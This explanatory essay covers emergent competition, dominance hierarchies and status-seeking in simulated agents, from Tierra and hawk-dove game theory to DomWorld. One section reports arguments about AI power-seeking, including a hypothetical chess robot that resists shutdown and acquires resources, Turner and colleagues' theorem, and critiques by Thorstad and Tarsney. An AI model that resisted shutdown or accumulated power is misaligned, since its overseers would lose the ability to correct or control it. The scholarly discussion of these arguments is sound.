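# Competition, dominance and status-seeking that emerge in simulated agents without being programmed

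## What it means for a social behaviour not to be programmed

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described a computer memory in which he had placed one short program that could only copy itself. Copying errors soon produced shorter programs that had lost the copying routine and ran their neighbours' routine instead. Ray had not written any of these programs, which he called parasites.

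Researchers have since described many cases of this kind. Simulated agents (programs, virtual creatures, robots, chatbots playing characters) have come to attack one another, sort themselves into ranks or keep prices high together without being programmed to. Research on the subject grew out of artificial life, a field that studies living processes by building imitations of them, and now includes work in machine learning, economics and the study of animal behaviour.

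Two objectives are easy to confuse in such cases. The *designed objective* is what the builder specified for the agents to achieve, such as a score, a reward or a written instruction. The *observed objective* is the goal an outsider would ascribe to an agent from its behaviour alone. Someone watching Ray's parasites might say that they aim to exploit their hosts, but Ray gave his programs no aim, only the ability to copy themselves. It is hard to say how much weight to give such an ascription.

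### How simulated agents come by their behaviour

An evolutionary program starts with a population of candidate designs, often strings of numbers that fix how a creature is built or how it reacts. The computer runs each candidate, scores it with a *fitness function*, copies the high scorers with small random changes and discards the rest. After many rounds, every surviving design descends from high scorers, even if no candidate ever learned or wanted anything. Ray's system was unusual because it had no written fitness function, so whatever copied itself fastest became common.

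Reinforcement learning changes an agent during its own existence, whereas evolution replaces it with altered descendants. The agent has a *policy*, a mapping from what it observes to what it does, which usually begins close to random. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm updated every agent's policy after each batch of 512 episodes, using the actions and rewards from that batch. When several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment, so a policy that brought high reward earlier in training may bring little later because the other agents have changed.

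A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a program trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model learns patterns and facts from its training text, and sometimes whole passages, which it can reproduce word for word, as *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) notes. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. To turn the model into an agent, a researcher runs it in a loop: a prompt describes a role and a situation, the model writes what the character does next, an ordinary program carries out that action, and the result goes into a memory that becomes part of the next prompt. In many such experiments the model stays the same between turns, and the character's behaviour changes because the prompt has changed.

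### The emergence test

Behaviour that no rule of a simulation states, and that arises from interaction, goes by the name *emergent*. By the late 1990s people in artificial life were using the word so freely that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed something like a certification mark for it. (They set out the same test in a 1999 journal article, "Design, Observation, Surprise! A Test of Emergence".) Their model was Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which sidesteps the definition of intelligence and asks what an observer can tell. They imagine a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and they grant the label when three conditions hold:

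- *Design.* The designer built the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in some language L1.
- *Observation.* The observer knows the design completely, but describes what the whole system does over time in a different language, L2.
- *Surprise.* The causal link from L1 to L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is an artificial ant on a grid of black and white cells. L1 contains only two rules. The ant paints a black cell white and turns left when it lands on one, and it paints a white cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends without end. The ant passes the test because the highway isn't specified in the rules and few people who read them would foresee it.

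Luc Steels built a robot with two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together made it follow walls. He called the wall-following emergent because no part of the robot senses or uses its distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily work out that the robot will follow walls.

Surprise is a weak criterion for emergence, as Ronald and colleagues' own examples show. In 1987, Craig Reynolds published a simulation of birds that followed three steering rules: keep your distance from your neighbours, match their heading, and stay near them. The birds formed flocks that parted around obstacles and closed up again, which was widely counted as emergence. Twelve years later, Ronald and colleagues allowed that flocking might no longer qualify because computer graphics had made it familiar, even though the simulation had not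 changed.

They partly accept this objection, arguing that emergence requires an observer, so it is not a flaw that the label depends on one. Because people are easily surprised, they also narrow the criterion to how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to connect the rules with the result. They suggest that researchers who intend to claim emergence should write down beforehand what they expect to see. Ronald and Sipper later graded surprise in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, from none, through the bounded surprise that an engineer plans for, to utter bewilderment.

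This deals with conjuring tricks, but not really with the birds, which surprised people for years until they became familiar. It also doesn't settle whether anybody asked for the behaviour, which is the question that matters most for aggression and rank. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) later applied the test to robots that had evolved to avoid obstacles or follow walls, and called the result emergent because nobody can fully explain it in terms of sensors and motors. But the paper notes in passing that the fitness function is usually written in L2, the language used to describe the observed behaviour. The designer rewarded wall-following and got wall-following, yet the behaviour still passes the test as emergent. That verdict is fair if the question is how the wiring works, but wrong if it is whether anybody asked for the behaviour. A robot that evolved to fight under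 a score for knockouts would pass just as easily.

Ray's parasites are a better example of unprogrammed behaviour, because he used no score that could have rewarded them. He told the University of Delaware Messenger that he had not expected such creatures, but this is evidence only about his expectations. Whether the behaviour was programmed depends on how much of it he had already supplied.

### Where a behaviour can get in without being named

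In a simulation of ten agents foraging for berries on a grid, bullying can enter the simulation in at least four places, even if the designer never types the word "bully".

The set of actions available to agents is the easiest design choice to overlook. Suppose foragers can step, eat or shove, where a shove moves a neighbour one square. A forager that picks actions at random will shove a third of the time and will eventually shove a neighbour off a berry. Selection or reward can then make shoving more common. If the foragers had no shove action, training could not produce shoving. Ray stated explicitly that his instruction set and operating system determined which relationships between programs were possible. A program could run a neighbour's code, which made parasitism possible, but could not overwrite it.

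Payoffs, including scarcity, also affect which behaviours emerge. If berries grow back everywhere at once, a forager gains nothing by guarding a square. But suppose there is only one bush, and every forager loses some energy each turn and is deleted when it reaches zero. Any design that happens to keep others away from the bush will then outlast designs that don't.

A game's payoffs can also favour a social behaviour without fully determining it. Rachum and colleagues had their agents play Chicken, a game in which each of two players chooses "hawk" (escalate) or "dove" (yield). Two doves get 0 each, two hawks get −10 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets −2. It is better to yield against a hawk (−2 beats −10) and to escalate against a dove (5 beats 0). The only stable outcomes in which both players make a definite choice are therefore those where one escalates and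 the other yields. The payoffs don't determine which agent yields, whether the same agent yields next time, or whether all the pairs together form a ranking.

An agent's decision rule can build in even more of the result. Suppose each forager has a confidence score of 10 and follows one rule: attack a neighbour whose score is no higher than its own, otherwise retreat. The winner of an encounter gains a point and the loser drops one. When two foragers first meet, both attack, and a coin toss decides the winner, leaving the scores at 11 and 9. If they meet only each other from then on, the gap can only widen and the loser will always retreat. The rule produces a ranking even though no ranking is written into the code. It is a crude *winner-loser effect*, in which winning raises the chance of winning the next conflict and losing lowers it. Many animals show this effect, so a modeller may have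 good reason to include it, but the resulting hierarchy is then a consequence of the effect and not evidence that agents would discover it unaided. DomWorld, a well-known simulation of primate groups, also gives its agents a fixed rule for when to attack and when to flee. Rachum and colleagues supplied only a standard learning algorithm and the payoffs, with no such rule.

In simulations that use language models, social behaviour can also come from the training data. Suppose the foragers are replaced with ten copies of a model, each told that it is a castaway on an island with a single coconut tree. By the third day, one castaway has proposed himself as leader and another is hiding coconuts. The prompt included no instruction to do either, but many castaway stories contain both, and a program that continues text in likely ways would be expected to follow the same pattern. A first check would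 be to give the characters neutral labels and replace the coconuts with numbered tokens.

Researchers disagree about how far leaked training data explains emergent behaviour in groups of language models. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the two are "observationally equivalent", meaning that an observer could not tell them apart. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers they criticised agreed that data contamination is an important methodological problem but denied that it accounts for their main results.

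Every simulation needs actions, an environment and some way for agents to choose, so designing these parts does not make a result worthless. But it does make "nobody programmed it" a matter of degree. The claim is stronger when an experimenter changes one part at a time and the behaviour persists, or disappears for a reason that someone had predicted.

### Competition, dominance, status and status-seeking

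Competition, dominance and status-seeking are easy to conflate, but each needs its own evidence. When two agents go for the same berry and one of them usually gets it, further evidence is needed before calling that agent an "alpha" or saying that it wants power.

Of the three behaviours, *competition* requires the least of an agent. Two agents compete if one does better when the other is removed. Two seedlings in one pot compete in this sense, without having to recognise each other as rivals or recognise anything at all.

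*The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) uses the biologist Carlos Drews's definition of *dominance*: over repeated conflicts, the same member of a pair consistently wins, and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Identifying dominance therefore requires watching the same pair many times. A single won fight does not count, and neither does a long series of hard fights that the stronger animal always wins. Rachum and colleagues measure dominance by comparing how often each agent escalates. An agent's aggressiveness toward a partner, *g*, is the share of their meetings in which it escalates, and A dominates B when *g*(A) − *g*(B) exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.55. If A escalates in nine meetings out of ten and B in two, the difference is 0.7 and A dominates. If both escalate in nine out of ten, neither dominates, even though they are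 competing fiercely.

Under this definition, dominance is a relationship between two individuals, so a bird may dominate one neighbour and yield to another. A group's *dominance hierarchy* is the set of all these relationships. It is also called a pecking order, after the hens that Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described in 1922. The hierarchy is *linear* if it contains no cycles, that is, no case where A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

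Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, define *status* as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. A workable test for it is whether others keep giving way to an agent that can no longer hurt them or withhold anything from them. Habit could produce the same result for a while, so it helps to add newcomers who have seen the agent's skill but never lost to it. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White drew a similar distinction between dominance, which works through fear, and prestige, which others confer on the skilled. They thought prestige was unique to humans, according to *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*. Biologists often write "dominance status" for a position that rests entirely on conflicts, so using the phrase in a simulation paper does not show that the agents hold one another in esteem.

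*Status-seeking* is acting in order to raise one's rank, and holding a high rank is poor evidence of it. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that a moment's courage or luck often decided which hen came out on top. If one hen always yields to another, that shows only dominance. But a middle-ranking hen that keeps leaving a full feeder to challenge the bird above her, with no food at stake, gives up feeding time for a chance to rise. If she attacks the birds below her just as often, she is merely aggressive, since beating them would not change her rank. Status-seeking becomes the better explanation if she picks only the fights that could move her up.

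Experimenters have run a test of this sort on people. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler had participants compete in a two-stage game for a risky, all-or-nothing prize, and found them willing to give up some material gain in order to obtain status that brought no money. The published version, *Status as a Valued Resource*, reports the same result in five national cultures, though the strength of the striving varied a good deal. Wanting status and having it can even pull in opposite directions. In five studies with 1,811 participants in all, Choi and Anderson found that people grant less status to those who seem to want it badly, chiefly because such people look selfish. (The studies manipulated or measured how much a person *seemed* to want status, which may differ from how much the person did.)

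If high rank brings more berries later, a simulated agent rewarded only for berries may well give up some now to gain rank. It is then seeking rank only as a means, whereas Huberman and colleagues made the stronger claim that people seek status for its own sake. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can change the simulation so that rank no longer affects the supply of berries, and let the agent go on learning. An agent that sought rank only for the berries should in time stop giving them up for it.

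## Theory: how scarcity produces rivalry and repeated conflict produces rank

Competition requires only copying and a limit on space, and any computer memory has both. A forager that gives up berries for rank needs much more: a memory, a reward to work towards and rivals it can tell apart.

### Competition in a full memory

Suppose a memory has room for 1,000 programs and holds 990 of a slow type and 10 of a fast type. At each step, every program leaves copies of itself and disappears. A slow program leaves 1.0 copies on average and a fast one 1.1, and the operating system deletes any surplus at random. After one step there are 990 slow copies and 11 fast ones, so one is deleted. The ratio of fast to slow starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10 per cent at each step. The two types are equally common when 1.1ⁿ = 99, after about 48 steps. After another 48, the slow type is down to about 1 per cent.

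The slow programs copy themselves as well at the end as at the beginning, and with unlimited memory there would still be 990 of them. Their number falls only because the fast type fills places their own copies would have taken. This is competition in the sense defined earlier, because removing one type would leave the other better off, even though neither type has a goal or can detect the other.

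The general rule is the *replicator equation*:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it copies itself, and φ is the average rate across all types, weighted by their shares. A type spreads if it copies faster than the average and shrinks if it copies more slowly. In the example φ starts at 1.001, so the slow type barely shrinks, but φ climbs towards 1.1 as the fast type takes over. (The equation treats time as continuous, which brings the crossing point forward slightly, to about 46 units of time.)

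The equation is exact only for a population so large that luck averages out. If there are ten fast programs and the number of copies each one leaves follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, the fast type dies out about one time in seven. The equation also leaves out mutation. It describes only how existing types spread or decline, so it could explain why Ray's parasites spread but not how they arose.

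### From fighting to yielding

Taking up room is a mild form of rivalry. Fighting is different because the gain from it depends on how the other party responds, so fᵢ in the equation now varies with the mix of types in the population instead of being fixed.

Many animals fight with restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and biologists used to explain this by saying that all-out fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal. They programmed five fighting strategies, gave every contestant the same fighting ability and no memory of earlier contests, and ran 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings. A contestant gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, with smaller adjustments for scratches and lost time.

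Their "Hawk" always fought dangerously, while their "Mouse" never did and fled as soon as its opponent turned dangerous. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points and a mouse 19.5, so mice would spread. In a population of mice, a hawk averaged 80 and a mouse 29, so hawks would spread. Neither is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning one that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population follows it. They judged that "Retaliator", which fights gently unless its opponent escalates and then hits back, was stable. In a population of retaliators, only Mouse did as well as Retaliator.

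None of these contestants reasons about what to do. Maynard Smith (1989) later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that in this theory "natural selection replaces reason". The same arithmetic applies to evolved programs.

Restraint depends on the penalty for giving way being small. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk would become the best strategy if retreating uninjured carried the same 100-point penalty as a serious injury. They compared this to a species in which each animal fights only once in its life and all its reproduction depends on the outcome. A simulation that deleted every forager that lost a contest over a berry would have much the same effect.

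Later work often cuts the list to two strategies, the hawk and the dove, which replaces the mouse. The dove fights only in ritual form and retreats from a hawk, as the London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* explains. This is the game of Chicken from the previous section, with the same payoffs: 5 for a hawk and −2 for a dove when they meet, 0 each for two doves, and −10 each for two hawks. The hawk's 5 reflects scarcity, because if two doves could each get as much by sharing, neither would ever gain by escalating.

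Suppose that agents meet at random and can't tell one another apart. If a share p of them play hawk, a hawk can expect 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p, and a dove can expect −2p. The two are equal at p = 5/13, or about 38 per cent. With these payoffs, the replicator equation for the share of hawks becomes:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5 − 13p)

Hawks therefore spread when they make up less than 5/13 of the population and decline when they make up more. The same balance results if every agent plays hawk with probability 5/13. Either way, the average payoff is −10/13, or about −0.77, and about 15 per cent of meetings are fights between two hawks. Everyone would be better off in a population of doves, where each gets 0, but a single hawk there would get 5. Selection has made the population worse off here, whereas in the full memory it raised the average copying rate.

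### Rank as a convention

The result changes if agents can recognise one another. Suppose A always escalates against B, and B always yields. A gets 5 and B gets −2, an average of 1.5. As before, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so the arrangement holds without anyone enforcing it.

B is still worse off than it would be in the anonymous population (−2 against −0.77), but it can't regain that higher payoff by itself. In larger groups, a smaller share of agents is worse off. If six agents form a linear hierarchy and meet one another equally often, their average payoffs from top to bottom are 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2, so only the agent at the bottom does worse than under anonymity.

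Recognition also makes the old balance unstable. Let a be the probability that A escalates against B, and b the probability that B escalates against A. A does better by escalating whenever b is below 5/13, and B does better by escalating whenever a is below 5/13. If a starts at 0.40 and b at 0.37, on either side of 5/13 (about 0.385), A gains by escalating more and B gains by escalating less. If both adjust gradually in the direction that benefits them, the gap widens until A always escalates and B always yields. If the starting values are swapped, B becomes dominant instead. This feedback resembles a winner-loser effect, but it comes from the payoffs and doesn't require a rule about confidence.

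A became dominant only because of a small head start. Maynard Smith and Geoff Parker had reached a similar conclusion about animals in 1976. In Maynard Smith's account, a difference in size, age, sex or ownership can settle a contest without a fight, even if it changes neither the value of the prize nor the odds of winning. He compared this to tossing a coin. The contestants need only a difference that both can detect and a shared habit of acting on it. The opposite habit, in which the owner yields to the newcomer, would satisfy the same test in Chicken.

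Maynard Smith's evidence that real animals settle contests by arbitrary cues is mixed. Funnel-web spiders contest a web by vibrating it, which reveals their weights, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back can turn it into a winner, so the spiders respond to apparent weight. But heavier spiders may well win real fights too, so the cue may not be arbitrary. Ownership is a better example. Maynard Smith wrote that a territory is sometimes worth more to its owner and sometimes not, and that ownership would settle the contest either way.

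When simulated agents are equally strong, distinct identities are enough for rank to form. In the experiment that used these payoffs, Rachum and colleagues let each agent observe only which opponent it was facing.

The game of Chicken explains dominance between two agents better than it explains a pecking order. Six agents form 15 pairs, and each pair can settle in two ways, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes, of which only 720 are linear hierarchies. If coin tosses decided every pair, a group of six would form a linear hierarchy about 2 per cent of the time. If linear hierarchies are frequent, something must therefore connect one pair's result to another's, and winner-loser effects are one candidate.

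The payoffs also allow A and B to take turns, with A escalating on odd-numbered days and B on even-numbered ones, so neither has to be a permanent loser. Each would get 5 on one day and −2 on the next, for an average of 1.5. The pair's average is the same as under a fixed ranking, but the split is fairer, and neither could gain by breaking the pattern on a given day. But both need to know whose turn it is, which takes a memory of the last meeting or a signal that both can see. If they disagree about whose turn it is, they may both escalate and lose 10 points each. An agent that can observe only its opponent's name can't take turns, but it can learn to dominate or yield.

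### When seeking rank pays

So far, the agents have acquired ranks without seeking them. Suppose B now tries to overturn the arrangement while A goes on escalating. B loses 8 more points in each contested meeting than it would by yielding, because it gets −10 instead of −2. If A gives way after five such meetings, B has lost 40 extra points but gains 7 from every later meeting, because it gets 5 instead of −2, so it is ahead after six of them. If a challenge of five meetings succeeds only one time in ten, and B gives up when it fails, B needs 58 later meetings to break even on average. Even an agent that cares only about points may therefore have good reason to fight for rank, but only if it will meet the same rivals many times and gives enough weight to later rewards.

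A can make the same calculation, so the challenge may turn into a test of who holds out longer. Maynard Smith and Price analysed such contests between animals that can wear each other down but not injure each other. Suppose the prize is worth v and each animal has a limit on how much it will lose before giving up. No fixed limit is stable, because a rival with a slightly higher one would win. Choosing the limit x at random, with probability density (1/v)exp(−x/v), is stable. Two contestants that do this lose v between them on average, the whole value of the prize. Equals fighting over rank would then make no net gain on average, although neither could do better by refusing to fight.

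Winning a fight in front of others can bring more than the immediate prize, because onlookers may later yield to the winner without fighting. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, extended the hawk-dove game to animals that watch others' fights and adjust their behaviour towards the contestants. He found that selection favours some eavesdropping when losing an escalated fight is harmful enough.

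A reputation for recklessness can help an animal for a similar reason. Since the best response to a hawk is to retreat, Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal may benefit from feigning uncontrollable rage, at least until its rivals learn to recognize the bluff. A sign of real frenzy would be harder to dismiss. Their possible example was musth, a periodic state in which a dark fluid runs down a male elephant's face. Other elephants avoid an animal in musth, and it may keep a higher dominance status for a while afterward.

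### Power as a means to many ends

Rank over a neighbour is one of many things that could help an agent get what it wants. Omohundro argues more broadly that almost any objective gives an agent a reason to acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called such tendencies drives and wrote that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot meant only to play chess. It would resist shutdown, because it can't play chess while it is off, and it would try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these are useful for almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) links this to rivalry by noting that an agent that takes resources early can use them for longer and keep others from using them.

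The argument assumes an agent that plans ahead and takes whatever action best serves its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for Markov decision processes. In these models the agent observes the current state of its world and chooses an action, which leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The authors define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

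POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on a common scale. If the reward for each state is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one other, that state has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random draws averages 2/3.

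The proof works by counting the ways rewards can be assigned to final states. Suppose that going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of two. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and the highest reward is on the right in four of them. Going right is therefore optimal for most assignments, whatever the three numbers are. Shutdown is often a single final state, while staying on keeps many others within reach. In Pac-Man, a player that dies at once reaches only one "game over" screen, while one that stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

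The main theorem applies under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent's policy is optimal.
- The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.
- The larger of two sets of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states with others turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
- Neither set shares any states with the remaining long-run outcomes that could be optimal.

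The larger set is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the smaller one. This result is about where the agent ends up and doesn't imply that every step on the way increases its power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another leads to a state with power 2/3. The second move is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

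Trained agents may not meet these conditions. The authors caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks agents observe only part of the situation. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but have not proved it. Counting rearrangements also gives each one equal weight, although designers choose rewards for a purpose.

The theorem also does little to explain rivalry, because an agent can keep its options open without dominating anyone. The authors write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking tends to disempower other agents. They conjecture that agents that value the distant future highly would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. But the model's fixed probabilities fit poorly with a group in which every agent is still learning.

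In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful to them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He thinks it is even harder to show that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and argues that neither the leading informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorem shows this.

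Thorstad's objection is stronger for language models, whose training gives them a good grasp of human norms, than for a simulated forager rewarded only for berries, which has no competing values. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act.

One of Thorstad's examples complicates the test for status-seeking described earlier. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad treats this as a modest failure in a simple system, but it shows that training can lead an agent to pursue a means for its own sake. An agent that learned to seek rank because rank brought berries might keep seeking it after the berries stopped, at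 least until further training corrected this.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. He replaces the reinforcement-learning model with general decision trees and lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way, though he still assumes that it maximises expected utility. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without reference to the agent's goals. Often we can't tell which choice gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Predictions about power-seeking are firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A forager that could seize every bush on an island would qualify, but one choosing which of two neighbours to challenge would not.

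### What the payoffs leave open

Even two-player Chicken has three equilibria with these payoffs: A dominates, B dominates, or each player escalates with probability 5/13. Repeated play adds many others, including turn-taking. The gradual adjustment described above leads to a ranking, but a real training algorithm may not adjust that way. If an agent's neural network responds to every opponent in the same way, the agent is in effect still playing the anonymous game, even though it can see their names. Two agents that change their behaviour too sharply might both yield after a damaging fight, then both escalate because the other has just yielded, and never settle. We can use theory to work out which arrangements would be stable, but we have to run a particular algorithm to find out which one it reaches, if any.

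## Rule-based simulations: dominance hierarchies among identical agents

Small groups of animals often form linear hierarchies, which would be rare if each pair settled its rank independently. The best-known simulations of these hierarchies link the pairs through a programmed winner-loser effect. Winning a fight makes an agent more likely to win its next one, even against a different opponent, and losing makes it less likely to. In the simplest versions all the agents start out identical, so any ranking must come from the fights.

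### From bumblebees to DomWorld

In 1983 Paulien Hogeweg and Ben Hesper published a simulation of a bumblebee colony, which Hemelrijk (2000) explains in *Towards the integration of social dominance and spatial structure*. For most of the season, a bumblebee queen is the only member of her colony that reproduces. About two weeks before the end, her workers start laying eggs too, and she switches from producing workers to producing drones. The simulation reproduced this switch without the external cue that biologists generally supposed set its date. The simulated queen kept workers from laying by winning dominance contests against them, and every win or defeat made another of the same kind more likely. The workers divided into an elite and a common rank. As the colony grew, there were too many workers for the queen to suppress them all. Some rose in rank and began to lay, while the queen lost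 more contests and therefore produced more drones. The switch came at about the same time in fast-growing and slow-growing nests.

In 1988 Hogeweg cut the idea down to a group of agents that did little except stay together and fight. Charlotte Hemelrijk, her former student, built DomWorld on that model and applied it mostly to primates. It became one of the most widely published agent-based models in biology, according to Bryson (2008), in *Analysis and Replication of Hemelrijk's DomWorld*. (An agent-based model simulates individuals one by one instead of describing the group with averages.)

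### How a DomWorld fight works

DomWorld's agents live on a square of 200 by 200 units whose opposite edges join up, so it has no borders or corners. An agent can see others up to 50 units away within an angle of 120 degrees. When its turn comes, it does one of four things:

- If it sees nobody, it turns 90 degrees to the left or right at random.
- If its nearest neighbour is more than 24 units away, it moves towards that neighbour.
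- If somebody is closer than that but outside its "personal space" of a few units, it keeps going in the same direction.
- If somebody is inside its personal space, it may attack.

Hemelrijk tested three rules for deciding when to attack. An *obligate* attacker always fights. A *risk-sensitive* attacker first rehearses the fight mentally, with the same odds as a real one, and attacks only if it wins the rehearsal. An *ambiguity-reducing* attacker is more likely to attack agents closer to it in rank.

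Each agent carries a dominance value, Dom, which stands for its capacity to win. In most versions the other agents can read this value directly, much as many animals judge a rival by its posture or scent, so they don't need to recognise one another. If agent i attacks agent j, its chance of winning is:

P = Domᵢ / (Domᵢ + Domⱼ)

Both values then change, with w equal to 1 if the attacker wins and 0 if it loses:

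Domᵢ becomes Domᵢ + (w − P) × StepDom

Domⱼ becomes Domⱼ − (w − P) × StepDom

StepDom represents the intensity of aggression, from slaps and threats near 0 to biting near 1. After a fight, the loser flees two units and the winner chases it for one.

When two agents with a value of 15 each fight at a StepDom of 1, each has an even chance of winning, so the winner gains half a point and the loser drops half a point. If they meet again at 15.5 and 14.5, the first winner's chance has risen only to 51.7 per cent. Once a pair has drifted apart to 20 and 10, the weaker agent has one chance in three. If it loses, as expected, the values move by a third of a point, to 20.33 and 9.67. If it wins, they move twice as far, by two thirds of a point, to 19.33 and 10.67.

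Hemelrijk calls this a damped positive feedback, but the damping is strong enough that a leader doesn't, on average, pull further ahead. The stronger agent in the example gains a third of a point two times out of three and loses two thirds of a point one time out of three, so its average change is zero. The same holds for any pair, because P(1 − P) − (1 − P)P = 0. The values spread because they change at random and nothing returns them to 15. After 100 fights against near-equals, an agent will typically be about 5 points from where it started if StepDom is 1, but only half a point if StepDom is 0.1. Leaving movement aside, mild agents would need about a hundred times as many fights to drift as far. Part of the difference between fierce and mild societies may therefore reflect how far each had drifted when the run ended.

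Hemelrijk programmed the agents to fight, so they don't discover aggression on their own. They gain no food or mates by fighting, since the fights stand for competition over unspecified resources. The rules contain no ranking and don't specify where in the group a strong or weak agent should be. A later section gives the results of a separate experiment on whether agents learn to escalate or yield when a reward depends on it.

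Neither the obligate nor the risk-sensitive rule meets the earlier test for status-seeking, although Hemelrijk presents both as ways of striving for high rank. An obligate attacker fights whoever is nearest, like the hen that attacks birds below her as often as birds above her. A risk-sensitive attacker prefers weaker opponents, and beating them raises its value least.

Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), has almost the opposite design, with a resource but, in its basic version, no fighting. Agents on a grid look around, move to the free square with the most sugar, eat some of what they collect and die if they run out. Soon a few agents hold large stores of sugar and many hold little, though the rules don't distinguish rich agents from poor ones. However, the agents differ from the start in how far they can see and how fast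 they burn sugar. A rich agent also has no rank in the sense used here, because other agents don't yield to it.

### What emerged from the fights

For the 2000 paper, Hemelrijk put ten identical agents in each group and ran every combination of rules ten times. At a StepDom of 1, the dominance values spread widely and produced a steep hierarchy, whereas at 0.1 they stayed close together.

The steep hierarchy had side effects that no rule specified. Obligate attackers still attacked at every opportunity, but they fought less over time because permanent losers had fled so often that they now kept their distance, which made opportunities rarer. Biologists often attribute such a decline in animals to an inner mechanism for avoiding fights once ranks are clear, which these agents lacked.

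Dominant agents also ended up in the middle of the group. Nearly everyone chases a low-ranking agent, which pushes it outwards, while a high-ranking agent mostly stays put. Agents in the middle then meet more opponents and so attack more often. The usual explanation for this pattern in animals is W. D. Hamilton's "selfish herd", in which each individual tries to keep others between itself and predators, but DomWorld has no predators and its agents have no preferred position in the group. The pattern did not develop with the ambiguity-reducing rule, because those agents tolerated neighbours of very different rank. The group's layout thus depends on who attacks whom as well as on how steep the hierarchy is.

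Linearity needs more cautious interpretation, because each agent has a single dominance value and the agents can therefore always be sorted from highest to lowest. If A's value exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, A must also be the favourite against C. Chance results can produce a temporary cycle, but the odds can't form one. The shared value links the outcomes of different pairs, unlike a game of Chicken between named opponents, and nearly guarantees a linear order once the values differ. Hemelrijk's own experiments support this. She gave some agents a memory of each opponent in place of the public value, so that each formed its own opinion of everyone's strength. These more sophisticated agents formed weaker hierarchies at every setting and could get into lasting cycles.

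Hemelrijk had earlier compared DomWorld with macaques, a genus of monkeys that includes both "despotic" species with steep hierarchies, such as the rhesus macaque, and more "egalitarian" ones, such as the Tonkean macaque. In *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies* she simulated groups of four males and four females, in a "Fierce" and a "Mild" version. Raising the intensity of aggression changed thirteen features of the simulated societies. Comparable macaque data existed for six of them, including how far apart the animals stayed and how often they attacked, and all six differed in the same direction as in real macaques. Matching six differences by changing one parameter is impressive, but the matches are not independent. Most of them follow from the steepness of the hierarchy, so a model that gets the steepness right will tend to get the others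 right too.

### How females came to outrank males

The males in that experiment started with a dominance value of 16 and the females with 8, so at first every male outranked every female. In the Fierce groups, some females later rose above some males, because harsher fighting causes large swings in value that turn some males into habitual losers and lift some females well above the rest.

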